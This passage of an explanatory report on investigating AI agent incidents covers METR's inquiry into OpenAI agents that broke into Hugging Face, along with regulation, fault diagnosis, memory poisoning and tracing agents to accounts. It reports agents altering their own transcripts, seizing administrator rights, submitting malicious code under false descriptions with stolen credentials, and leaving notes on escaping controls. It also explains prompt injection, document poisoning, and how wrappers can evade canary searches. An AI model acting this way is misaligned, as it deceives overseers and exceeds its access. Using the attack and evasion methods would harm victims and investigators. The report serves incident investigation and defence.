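An agent's transcript is therefore partly the suspect's own account, and it needs checking against a record the agent could not reach, such as Hugging Face's own server logs. The message board is less secure as evidence because agents could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy that Wijk and colleagues used, on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the board. Wijk and colleagues thought tampering unlikely because they had seen agents try and fail to delete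 messages, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

#### Gaps and missing times

Most of the transcripts also lacked some activity for ordinary technical reasons. The agents' containers (isolated environments) sometimes reset and wiped the latest part of the record, and some transcripts seemed to stop early. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board in the main week, even though they had at least a partial transcript for nearly every agent that wrote there.

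The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To put events in order, the investigators looked for points where a transcript showed the time, for example because an agent ran a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough for most purposes, but they would not be accurate enough to decide which of two agents had an idea first if both were in a stretch with few known times.

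#### Who chose the sample

An incomplete set of records can be more misleading than an altered one. Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added around 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators tried to trace a random sample of the board's messages to their authors, but succeeded for only three of the 15 that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

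OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the earlier set. The investigators first learned from these that agents had successfully altered their transcripts, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed. Nothing suggests that OpenAI hid anything in the first selection, but it had searched for what it already knew about, so it was likely to miss what it didn't. Investigators do better to request records by a neutral rule, such as every run in a given week, and then test the result with a random sample.

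#### AI analysts

Most of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people could not read them in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but Wijk and colleagues called them "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

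GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analyzing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent had obtained approval from other agents on the board. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of an analyst lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

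The investigators had little choice of which model to use for their analysis. OpenAI's filters against hacking at first interfered with their work, until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Hugging Face had no such arrangement when commercial models refused to help with its own analysis, so it used an open-weight model. An investigator who expects to read malicious code should have a suitable model ready beforehand, preferably one from a company that is not under investigation.

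### An investigation by invitation

Wijk and colleagues worked on site at OpenAI with the company's permission. At the end of July they agreed on seven questions, including which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, how their reasoning developed and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI added one of these questions, on whether the benchmark's design had contributed to the incident. The plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, partly to address gaps in the data that the team had noted in its drafts, and the visits totaled six days.

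OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators could not look into whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. So the report is good evidence of what the agents did and thought in one week, but very little evidence of whether OpenAI should have foreseen the incident.

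OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained over 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. In return, Wijk and colleagues could state at the top whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so, and they stated that it had not. This is a sensible protection, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgment about the removed passages.

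Just before the agreement, METR had published its own view of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it asked for four kinds of access, and it expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its team at OpenAI got part of this:

- **Running the models involved.** The team could use GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not use the unreleased prototype that had done most of the damage, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.
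- **Complete transcripts.** By the third visit the team had nearly all of them for the agreed period. It had to request data from OpenAI and could not search the company's systems itself.
- **Interviews with staff.** The team spoke with nine researchers in some depth.
- **Automated searches of training data.** These were outside the agreed scope, as were all other questions about the effects of training.

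METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The more serious pressure on its independence is that it needs companies to invite it again. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is some evidence in their favour, since they contradicted the public explanation that the agents were mainly after test answers and published the finding about altered transcripts. So an invited team can report unwelcome facts, but it can't insist on investigating a question the company doesn't want asked.

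### What air-accident investigators can do

Plane crash investigators have a legal right to examine the evidence without waiting for permission. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where a crash happens opens an investigation, and the investigator in charge has unrestricted control over the wreckage and the flight recorders. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter the site, inspect records and issue subpoenas.

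The NTSB relies on the companies involved because they know the aircraft best. A manufacturer or an airline may join as a party to the investigation and contribute engineers, but not lawyers or insurers. The NTSB alone decides what to ask and writes the conclusions. It also restricts what the parties may say publicly about an ongoing investigation. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company approved the questions and could remove material from the investigators' report.

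Air investigations also avoid assigning blame. Annex 13 makes preventing accidents their sole purpose, and American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. An AI developer that opens its records to outsiders has no comparable protection, and OpenAI faced several state inquiries within months of opening its records.

Copying the NTSB would not be simple. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as nascent in AI safety, so a new agency would have powers before it had well-tested methods. It would also need technical staff who could work with unreleased models, and a way to protect trade secrets. Even strong powers cannot recover lost records. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the event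 after two hours. Congress responded the same year by requiring recorders that keep 25 hours. A duty to keep logs for AI agents likewise has to be in place before an incident.

### Duties to keep records and report incidents

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the logs must provide enough traceability to identify risky situations and reconstruct how the system functioned. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that make and use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

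Article 73 requires the maker of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout that engineers repair by morning might not count as irreversible. Until it has informed the authorities, the maker may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A maker that quickly replaced a faulty update to fix the problem could break this rule.

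The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. EU institutions have since moved to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too. Article 55, in force since August 2025, separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

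Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which the break-in at Hugging Face did not. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the altered transcripts meet that test. SB 53 also imposes no general duty to log what agents do.

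New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred.

None of these laws secured the records of the July intrusion. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general (2026) sent OpenAI a letter that said "we ask that OpenAI take immediate steps" to preserve all potentially relevant material. This was a request, not an order. News coverage varied in how forceful it made the letter sound, and Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* presents it as a warning. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, says they also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the kind of tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it had them under control. The Next Web's *15 states want every record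 of the OpenAI agent* reports that the request covered OpenAI's response, earlier cases, and notes in which an agent had reportedly told future versions how to escape the company's controls.

Such a request still has legal weight, because American courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and OpenAI could hardly claim not to foresee one after receiving the letter. Compulsory demands followed. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes another. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware, whose officials had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, also served one. California sued on November 16, according to Associated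 Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

A state can use a subpoena to ask the questions that METR had to leave out, such as what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, but it can only obtain records that still exist. The letter of August 3 came three weeks after the agents had left Hugging Face's servers, and until then, whether the records survived depended almost entirely on OpenAI's own habits. The reporting laws would not have helped much sooner, because their deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until July 20.

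## Ruling in or out a software fault or a hijacked agent

Once the records are safe, it makes sense to test for a software fault before looking for an attacker. Faults are common, testing for them takes fairly little effort, and an undiscovered fault can cause the same damage again the next day. No single test is conclusive, because an attacker or a misbehaving model can imitate almost any sign of a fault.

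### The order of tests

Investigators start with whatever changed shortly before the incident, such as an update, a new version of the model or a new setting. A failure that begins minutes after an update is evidence that the update is faulty. In the invented outage at the power company, the vendor's update was two days old, which is weaker evidence, because a company that installs dozens of updates a year will have installed one shortly before almost any incident. Attackers can also use an update to get in, as they did in 2020, when intruders hid malicious code in a routine update of SolarWinds' network-management software and thousands of customers installed it. Settings deserve the same attention as code, as the wrongly configured tests at Anthropic showed in 2026.

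The next step is to see whether the failure repeats on a clean copy, meaning a fresh installation of the same versions on machines no intruder could have touched. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) advises re-creating an AI failure from the preserved data, settings and model, and simulating any physical equipment involved. For the outage, engineers could connect the updated control software to a simulated grid and replay the night's commands. If a command to test eleven spare breakers opens eleven live ones, the software is faulty and could have caused the outage without an intruder.

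Investigators learn much less when a failure doesn't repeat. If an agent makes a harmful choice in one run out of 50, a set of 20 runs will miss it about two times in three. Investigators would need about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Exponent suggests fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices. This helps to repeat one particular run but doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

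The copy also won't reproduce the failure if the cause is in the agent's notes or stored documents and the copy leaves them out. Investigators should therefore restore this material and run the test again.

A failure confined to one version also supports a software fault. Suppose other power companies with the new update also lost breakers that week, while companies with the old version lost none. The update would then be the likely cause. But attackers also depend on particular versions. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, for example, spread among Windows machines that lacked a certain patch. Checking whether the affected machines received unusual traffic before they failed helps distinguish an attack from a fault.

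Software faults don't choose valuable targets or hide evidence. If the eleven breakers all supplied military bases, or the login records had been deliberately deleted, investigators would have good reason to suspect a hostile actor. They would also have to consider whether the model acted on its own, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face sought out particular datasets and altered some transcripts without any person wanting them to. A fault can look selective if the affected sites happen to share a supplier, and a crash can also destroy logs. Someone may even have planted the evidence of selection, as states have done.

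Last, investigators go through what the agent had read before it acted. If they find a passage that calls for the harmful step and that an outsider could have written, someone may have hijacked the agent. The passage might be a coincidence, so investigators remove it and run the agent again several times to see whether it still takes the step. Some agent software, such as OpenClaw, doesn't save the full text that the model receives, in which case finding no such passage is weak evidence that there was none. This test comes last because it takes the most work and depends most on good logs, but it should come sooner if nothing has changed recently and the agent reads a lot of outside material.

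### Two failures that looked like attacks

#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent its customers a small configuration file, and their computers began to crash. Microsoft later estimated that about 8.5 million were affected. Systems at airlines, banks and hospitals failed that same morning, and many people assumed a cyberattack. A separate fault in Microsoft's cloud service had begun the evening before, which made the outage look even larger. Within hours, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote that it was not a cyberattack, and Australia's cyber security coordinator said that nothing suggested one.

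The pattern of crashes supported them. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and computers that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines. The company published a preliminary review five days after the crash and a full root cause analysis after 18 days, on August 6. The analysis traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the program, one of which expected 21 inputs while the other supplied only 20. The new file was the first to need the missing input, so the program read memory past the end of the inputs it had and crashed Windows.

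The mismatched code had been on customers' computers since February, so an investigator who considered only that week's changes would have found the file that set off the crash but not the defect behind it. Criminals also exploited the confusion that day by sending out fake repair tools, but this hostile activity had nothing to do with the cause of the crash. CrowdStrike was investigating its own mistake, but outsiders had little need to trust its findings, because the file was on millions of machines and anyone with the skill could examine it.

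#### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal took much longer to explain. At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, Spain lost 15 gigawatts of generation in about five seconds. The government said this was 60 percent of the electricity in use. The next day the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said it had found no intrusion into its control systems. It called this conclusion preliminary, according to Clark and Weise (2025) in *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*.

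Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez welcomed the finding but would not rule anything out until government specialists had examined the logs of Red Eléctrica and the private power companies. He also told the public that there was no conclusive evidence of a terrorist attack, according to La Moncloa's *Comparecencia del Presidente del Gobierno* (2025). A reporter at the press conference told him that the National High Court was investigating possible sabotage.

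In his order, published by the Audiencia Nacional (2025), Judge José Luis Calama stated that the cause was unknown and that cyberterrorism was one possibility. He cited a cyberattack that caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2016, and he gave Red Eléctrica, the police and Spain's national cryptology centre ten days to report. Opening the inquiry quickly was reasonable because logs disappear. But after an hours-long blackout, the public could easily take news of a terrorism inquiry to mean that terrorism had been established as the cause.

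Official denials were also narrower than they sounded. On May 14, Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, told parliament that there was no evidence of a cyberattack on the grid operator. PV Tech's *Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April's blackout* (2025) presents this as ruling out any cyberattack, but her statement did not cover the companies that run the power plants.

A government committee covered those companies in a report completed on June 16, seven weeks after the blackout. According to the report, published by La Moncloa, the committee's security specialists examined the week before the blackout, giving priority to the final 15 minutes. They looked for unauthorised logins, malicious code, unexplained commands and movement between office networks and the networks that control equipment. They found no sign of an attack in the companies they examined. But the companies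 had supplied information voluntarily, some had no central store of logs, and others did not collect all the logs the specialists wanted.

From those logs alone, investigators could not have ruled out an attacker who had broken into a company with poor records. But the committee had a detailed electrical explanation that did not require an attacker. It described a chain reaction in which high voltage made generators disconnect, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The grid automatically cut off customers to protect itself, which may have raised the voltage further. The physics of the grid explains how this defence could make things worse, which might otherwise look like sabotage.

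An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, then reconstructed the sequence almost second by second. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the blackout from the loss of 355 megawatts in Granada at 12:32:57, through two larger losses about 20 seconds later, to the disconnection of the lines to France and Morocco at 12:33:21. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of causes: many renewable plants could not adjust to changes in voltage, some conventional generators did less to control voltage than the rules required, and some equipment disconnected at the wrong settings.

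The panel took almost eleven months. It published the facts on October 3, 2025, and the causes on March 20, 2026, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. When the facts came out, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in them indicated a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025). The judge closed his inquiry in January 2026, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026). By then, police had gone through 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica and found no mention of an intrusion, according to El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025*.

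Even then, nobody had settled who was to blame. ENTSO-E's panel left national authorities to decide liability, and in April 2026 Spain's energy regulator, CNMC (2026), opened penalty proceedings over suspected rule breaches.

CrowdStrike and Red Eléctrica both correctly ruled out an attack within about a day. But an outsider had much better reason to believe CrowdStrike, because the same failure had occurred on millions of separate machines. The blackout happened once, to one grid, and nobody could rerun it. An incident with a single AI agent is more like the blackout, unless investigators have saved enough to rerun the agent.

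### Outside instructions that look like the model's own failure

An AI agent can fail because of an attack even when its software works correctly and nobody has broken into it. Before each step, the software combines the agent's instructions and whatever it has retrieved into one text. The model has learned to give some parts of this text more weight than others, but nothing reliably stops it from treating a sentence in a retrieved document as an order, which is why prompt injection works. Because the agent then acts through its own account, the logs show an authorised agent doing something harmful.

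In a simple prompt injection, the planted text appears shortly before the harm, so it is probably still in the transcript. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in an agent's notes or in a document store it consults regularly, and the text can affect the agent's behaviour weeks later. By then, the agent may treat the text as established company information. Many document stores don't record who supplied each item, so an upload from a stranger looks the same as a policy from the legal department.

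*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store text from the text's authority to influence later decisions. A company may reasonably let customers upload documents without wanting its agents to follow instructions in them. Chen and colleagues argue that investigators should identify the step that gave stored text this authority, for instance when an agent summarised a customer's letter as a rule.

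A note can do harm without an attacker, for example if it was correct for one customer but the agent applies it to everyone. The agent would behave the same way after a poisoning, so investigators would need to know who wrote the note, and why, to tell the two cases apart.

### The "Misattribution Gap" experiment

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing methods can recognise poisoned memory as the cause of a failure. They call the inability to do so the Misattribution Gap. Their test system was a team of three agents that produced reports for a company's management. One agent looked up company policies, another summarised the obligations in them, and the third wrote the report. All three used the same document store, which held 90 genuine documents.

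The attacker could only upload a single document. It looked like an ordinary compliance policy, but it led the agents to include information that the rules prohibited, such as customers' account numbers or patients' medical record numbers. Ahad and colleagues prepared 70 of these documents, 50 for finance and 20 for health care. They ran the agents with and without each document, using five open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

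In 65 of the 70 cases, the document increased the number of violations and got past two specialised safety filters. In the other five, the main model disclosed the information just as often without the document. An investigator who found the document in one of those five cases and looked no further would have wrongly blamed it.

#### What the methods concluded

Ahad and colleagues then ran three automated methods on 64 cases in which the planted document had caused harm. The methods came from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for finding out which agent in a team made a mistake. One method processes the whole log at once, another repeatedly halves the log to narrow down the error, and the third goes through it step by step.

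| Method | Verdicts in the 64 cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | Memory in 32, the model in 32 | 50% |
| Repeated halving | The model in all 64 | 0% |
| Step by step | "Memory ambiguous" in all 64 | 0% |

The halving method identified the model as the cause every time. An organisation that believed that result would retrain or replace the model, leave the document in place, and see the same violations again. The step-by-step method also scored zero, which seems harsh, because its answer, "memory ambiguous", at least suggests where to look. Ahad and colleagues assume that an organisation given that answer would retrain the model anyway, but they did not test this on any organisation.

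They also argue mathematically that nobody can separate the two causes by examining the model alone, because any record left by a team with a poisoned memory could also have come from a badly trained model with a clean memory. The argument holds only if the investigator ignores the content of the documents that the agents retrieved. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. An investigator who read that reasoning and opened the document would have had a good chance of finding the cause.

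#### Removing one document at a time

Ahad and colleagues' own method is much closer to the clean-copy test. It first runs the agents three times to confirm that the harm repeats. It then removes one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and runs the agents three more times after each removal. If removing a document stops the harm, the method identifies that document as the cause.

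The method found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. An existing tool that looks for suspicious content found none of the planted documents, which is unsurprising, since Ahad and colleagues designed them to look innocent. In the three cases the method missed, the model kept disclosing patient identifiers after the document was gone.

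These figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is. Ahad and colleagues set targets in advance, and the method did not meet all of them at once until the sixth round. Between rounds, they increased the number of repeat runs for some models and replaced a borderline document. A careful attacker could also spread the instruction over several documents, and then removing any one of them might change nothing.

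Even a successful removal identifies only one necessary cause. The planted documents raised the average share of outputs with a violation by 69 percentage points with one model and 51 with another, so their effect also depended on the model.

#### How far the results generalise

The experiment has no cases in which the model was at fault. A method that always blamed memory would have scored 100 percent, so the scores cannot show how well any method tells the two causes apart. Ahad and colleagues compare the scores with 53.5 percent, the accuracy reported in Who&When for ordinary failures. But that figure measures how often a method picked the right agent from a team, which is a different task.

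They also report a probability of about 5 in 10 billion trillion that the halving method's result would arise by chance. That is the probability that a method that is right 53.5 percent of the time would give 64 wrong answers in a row, if the cases were independent. But the cases all follow the same design, so they are closer to one case repeated many times.

The tests were also narrow in scope. Nearly all used one agent framework and one type of document store, although four of five documents also worked in a small trial with another framework. The models were smaller than the leading commercial ones. Memory poisoning does happen outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft study that found 31 companies planting text in AI assistants' memories within 60 days. But nobody has measured how often real investigators blame the model for it. The experiment is good evidence that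 an automated method can be wrong every time on this kind of attack, and that investigators should check an agent's memory before retraining its model.

### An agent that emails out account numbers

Suppose a bank's agent sends a weekly payment summary to an outside accounting firm. One Monday, the summary includes the full account numbers of 3,000 customers. There are three explanations to separate:

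- An update to the email software has put account numbers in a column meant for invoice numbers.
- Someone has planted a document that tells the agent to include account numbers.
- The model has decided to add them because the accountants had complained that they could not match the payments.

The most useful comparison is between the email the model wrote and the email the bank sent. If only the sent version has account numbers, the software added them. If both have them, investigators need the full text the model received.

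| Record | Software bug | Injected instruction | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's draft and sent email | Only the sent email has account numbers | Both have them | Both have them |
| Full text the model received | Nothing asks for account numbers | A planted passage asks for them | Nothing asks for them |
| Upload records | Nothing relevant | An outsider, or someone using a stolen account, added the passage | Nothing relevant |
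| Repeat runs without the suspect passage | No suspect passage to remove | The numbers usually disappear | No suspect passage to remove; the numbers may return in some runs |

A bug can also occur before the model writes its draft, for example if the bank's database supplies account numbers labelled as invoice numbers. The draft and the sent email would then match, but the mislabelled data would be in the text that the model received. If the passage comes from a bank employee who misunderstood the privacy rules, the agent has followed a bad order given in good faith. The model's written reasoning may help to identify the cause, but in six of the 65 cases in Ahad and colleagues' experiment, the agent followed the planted document without citing it.

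Each wrong diagnosis leads to a repair that leaves the cause in place:

- If the bank mistakes the bug for an injected instruction, it restricts uploads and searches for an intruder, and the next summary contains account numbers again. If it blames the model instead, it pays for a replacement whose drafts go through the same faulty software.
- If the bank mistakes an injected instruction for a bug, it may add a filter that removes account numbers from emails. The document is still there, and another agent may follow it when writing a different report. If the bank blames the model, the replacement reads the same document. In both cases, nobody looks for the person who planted it.
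- If the bank mistakes the model's own choice for an injected instruction, it may delete a harmless document and accuse whoever uploaded it. The provider never hears of the problem, and the model may do the same at other banks. If the bank blames the software, an email filter won't stop the model from sharing the numbers some other way.

The right diagnosis can still lead to an incomplete repair. Chen and colleagues point out that stopping an event differs from repairing its cause, and that researchers have rarely tested whether a bad instruction survives in material derived from it. The bank's agent may have copied the planted rule into its own notes or learned from its old summaries to include account numbers. The bank would have to search the notes and summaries too, then check the Monday emails for several weeks.

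## Tracing an agent to a model provider and an account

A company attacked by a stranger's agent usually doesn't know whose agent it is, unlike the bank whose own agent emailed out account numbers. The company's logs show requests, commands and perhaps messages, but nothing that identifies the account under which the agent calls its model. The model provider knows which account made each call and what text went into the model, but it can't see what happened on the company's servers and may have no reason to think anything happened there.

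*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) uses the term "agent attribution" for the missing step of linking an observed interaction to the responsible account at the provider. An agent can send its traffic through proxies and rented machines, so an internet address often leads only to a hosting company, and the email address or social media profile it uses is disposable. A court can order a provider to disclose records, but investigators first need to know which provider to approach and roughly which session to ask about. A provider with millions of accounts can do little with a report that says only that an agent broke into a company on a certain day. Hugging Face and OpenAI overcame this problem in July 2026 because their separate findings happened to match.

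### Planting something to search for

Chocron and colleagues propose giving the provider something to look for. They call it a canary: distinctive content that the agent reads, that its software passes on to the model, and that therefore ends up in the provider's logs. The protocol has five steps:

1. An authorised party, such as a police force acting for the victim, works out how to reach the agent and what it reads. If the agent answers messages, the police can write to it. If it only makes its own contacts, they have to guess where it will go next, for instance to the next server in a range it is scanning.
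2. The police place the canary there and record when the agent reads it.
3. They send the canary to each participating provider, with a short time window around that moment.
4. Each provider searches the model inputs of every session active in the window and ranks the sessions that match.
5. The provider warns, slows down or suspends the account, or passes the result on for legal process.

The simplest canary is an exact piece of text, such as a random string, a file name or a case number. Any passage the agent has read also works if it is long enough and unique within the window. A victim may therefore have a canary without planting one. For example, if its server sent the intruder an error message with a unique code and kept a copy, a provider could search for that code.

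When agents passed text on unchanged, Chocron and colleagues found nearly every exact-text canary, with almost no false matches. But ordinary software often changes text before it reaches the model. A phone agent may transcribe a spoken code incorrectly, and a web agent may summarise a page. An operator who wants to hide can also install a wrapper, a program that rewrites everything before the model receives it. In early experiments, only about a fifth of the exact-text canaries in conversations survived paraphrasing.

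The second kind of canary is a property of meaning or style, such as a caller's anger or a web page's resemblance to the site of a small charity. Paraphrasing changes the words but usually preserves such properties, and the provider can detect them with a small classifier. Many innocent sessions also have an angry caller, so a single property is not enough to identify anyone. The police therefore pick a secret random combination of properties from a long list, and the provider reports the sessions that contain enough of them.

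### A scam agent, with numbers

Suppose an agent is running a romance scam and the police take over the victim's side of the chat. They randomly draw nine of the 30 writing patterns listed in Chocron and colleagues' conversation experiments, which allows about 14.3 million possible combinations. They rewrite the victim's messages to show those nine patterns, then ask the provider to search a time window in which 200,000 sessions were active.

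The provider has to decide how many of the nine patterns to require. In the experiments, the classifier wrongly detected any one pattern in 0.5 percent of conversations. If these errors were independent of each other, the choice would look like this:

| Patterns required | Innocent sessions expected to match | Chance of finding the scam session despite a well-informed wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | About 176 | 92% |
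| 4 of 9 | About 0.015 | 47% |

The last column comes from experiments in which the wrapper knew all 30 patterns and tried to turn each one it found into a different one. A wrapper that only paraphrased made little difference. The figures in the middle column were calculated using simple probability and are probably too low, because writing habits tend to occur together. In the earlier experiments, which used 20 patterns and required seven of them for a match, the search found nearly every marked chat but also matched about 1 percent of unmarked ones. At that rate, it would match 2,000 innocent sessions out of 200,000.

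If the scammer is still active the next day, the police can repeat the search with a new draw and look for an account that matches both times. With a threshold of two patterns, they would find the scammer's account about 85 percent of the time and would expect about 0.15 innocent accounts to match both times. These figures again assume independence, but a customer who naturally writes in many of these patterns could match on both days. If the scammer changes accounts overnight, neither account would match both times.

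The secret draw protects the search even though the list is public. A scammer whose wrapper perfectly removed 15 of the 30 patterns would escape the lower threshold only if at least eight of the nine drawn patterns were among those 15. The chance of that is about 0.7 percent. At the higher threshold, six would be enough, raising the chance to 21 percent. To be certain of escaping the lower threshold, he would have to remove 29 of the 30.

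### How strong the evidence is

Chocron and colleagues argue that a wrapper that removes canaries also removes information the agent needs. They tested this on 15 practice challenges with a hacking agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. The agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts without a wrapper, but in only four with a wrapper that searched for exact-text canaries. That wrapper still let 77 percent of the canaries in file names reach the model.

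The evidence is weaker for canaries carried by meaning. The agent solved 46 percent of challenges on unmarked pages. When the researchers added these canaries without a wrapper, its success rate was 50 percent in one condition and 21 percent in another. Because the results vary so much, we can't tell from this experiment how much a wrapper lowers the agent's success rate.

In the same hacking tests, a search that required five of seven properties found every marked session when there was no wrapper and 84 percent when the wrapper had the list of properties. It also matched 3.8 percent of unmarked sessions, which would add 380 false matches in a window with 10,000 sessions. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing the results. A search like this produces candidates that someone has to check, which may take more work than the search.

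The search should take a manageable amount of computation, which grows in proportion to the number of sessions in the window, regardless of the size of the full archive. Searching tokens, the form in which providers already store the text, was about twice as fast as searching characters. The speed tests covered up to 13,000 sessions, far fewer than a large provider handles at a busy time.

The protocol also depends on conditions that investigators don't control. To plant a canary, they need an agent that is still active, or a good guess about where it will go. By the time Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, the agents had been gone for three days, so only text they had already read could have served as a canary. The provider must also keep its logs at least until the request arrives. If a customer's agreement forbids storage, the protocol can't trace that customer unless the provider holds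 a short-lived copy.

The provider also has to be honest. That is a reasonable assumption when a stranger has misused its model, but less so when the agent is the provider's own, as in July. The provider would then be searching for evidence against itself, and outsiders could not tell whether it had found no match or was hiding one.

### Identifiers, bills and court orders

Canaries are one of several possible routes to an account, and investigators would normally combine them.

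| Method | What it can lead to | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Canary search | A session and its account | An agent that reads the canary and a provider that searches its logs |
| Agent identifier | The agent and, through a register, its user or operator | An operator who attaches the identifier |
| Model recognition | A likely model, and so perhaps a provider | Samples from known models and enough of the agent's writing or choices |
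| Cloud and payment records | Whoever rented a machine or paid a bill | A server address or an account to start from |
| Legal request | A name, contact details and login history | A known provider and some way to pick out the account |

An agent could carry a visible identifier, as a car carries a number plate. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, with information that people dealing with the instance can look up. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier would let someone stop one harmful agent without shutting down the rest.

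For accidents, an agent identifier would probably work better than any canary. If a badly configured shopping agent sends a website millions of requests an hour, the site's owner could use the identifier to look up the operator and ask them to stop the agent. A criminal, however, will leave the identifier off or steal someone else's. Websites could refuse agents without one, but the criminal's agent could then pose as a human visitor or an ordinary program, neither of which carries an identifier.

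Payments and servers leave records even if the operator doesn't cooperate. An agent has to run on a computer, and if that computer is rented, the cloud company will usually have the customer's payment details and login addresses. In the United States, investigators can subpoena many kinds of online service for a subscriber's name, address, session times and means of payment, but they generally need a warrant for the content of messages. If the company is abroad, a request through a legal assistance treaty can take months. Criminals pay with stolen cards or cryptocurrency, so the name on the bill may belong to another victim.

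### Recognising the model

An investigator who can recognise the model has a better idea of which providers to ask. Models have stable habits, some of them trivial. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked several models to choose a colour of the rainbow, 20 times each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. Their method puts such questions into the kind of check websites use to keep out bots. With ten answers, it picked the right model out of 25 in 99.0 percent of cases. With 30 answers, its accuracy was 99.7 percent across 28 combinations of agent and model.

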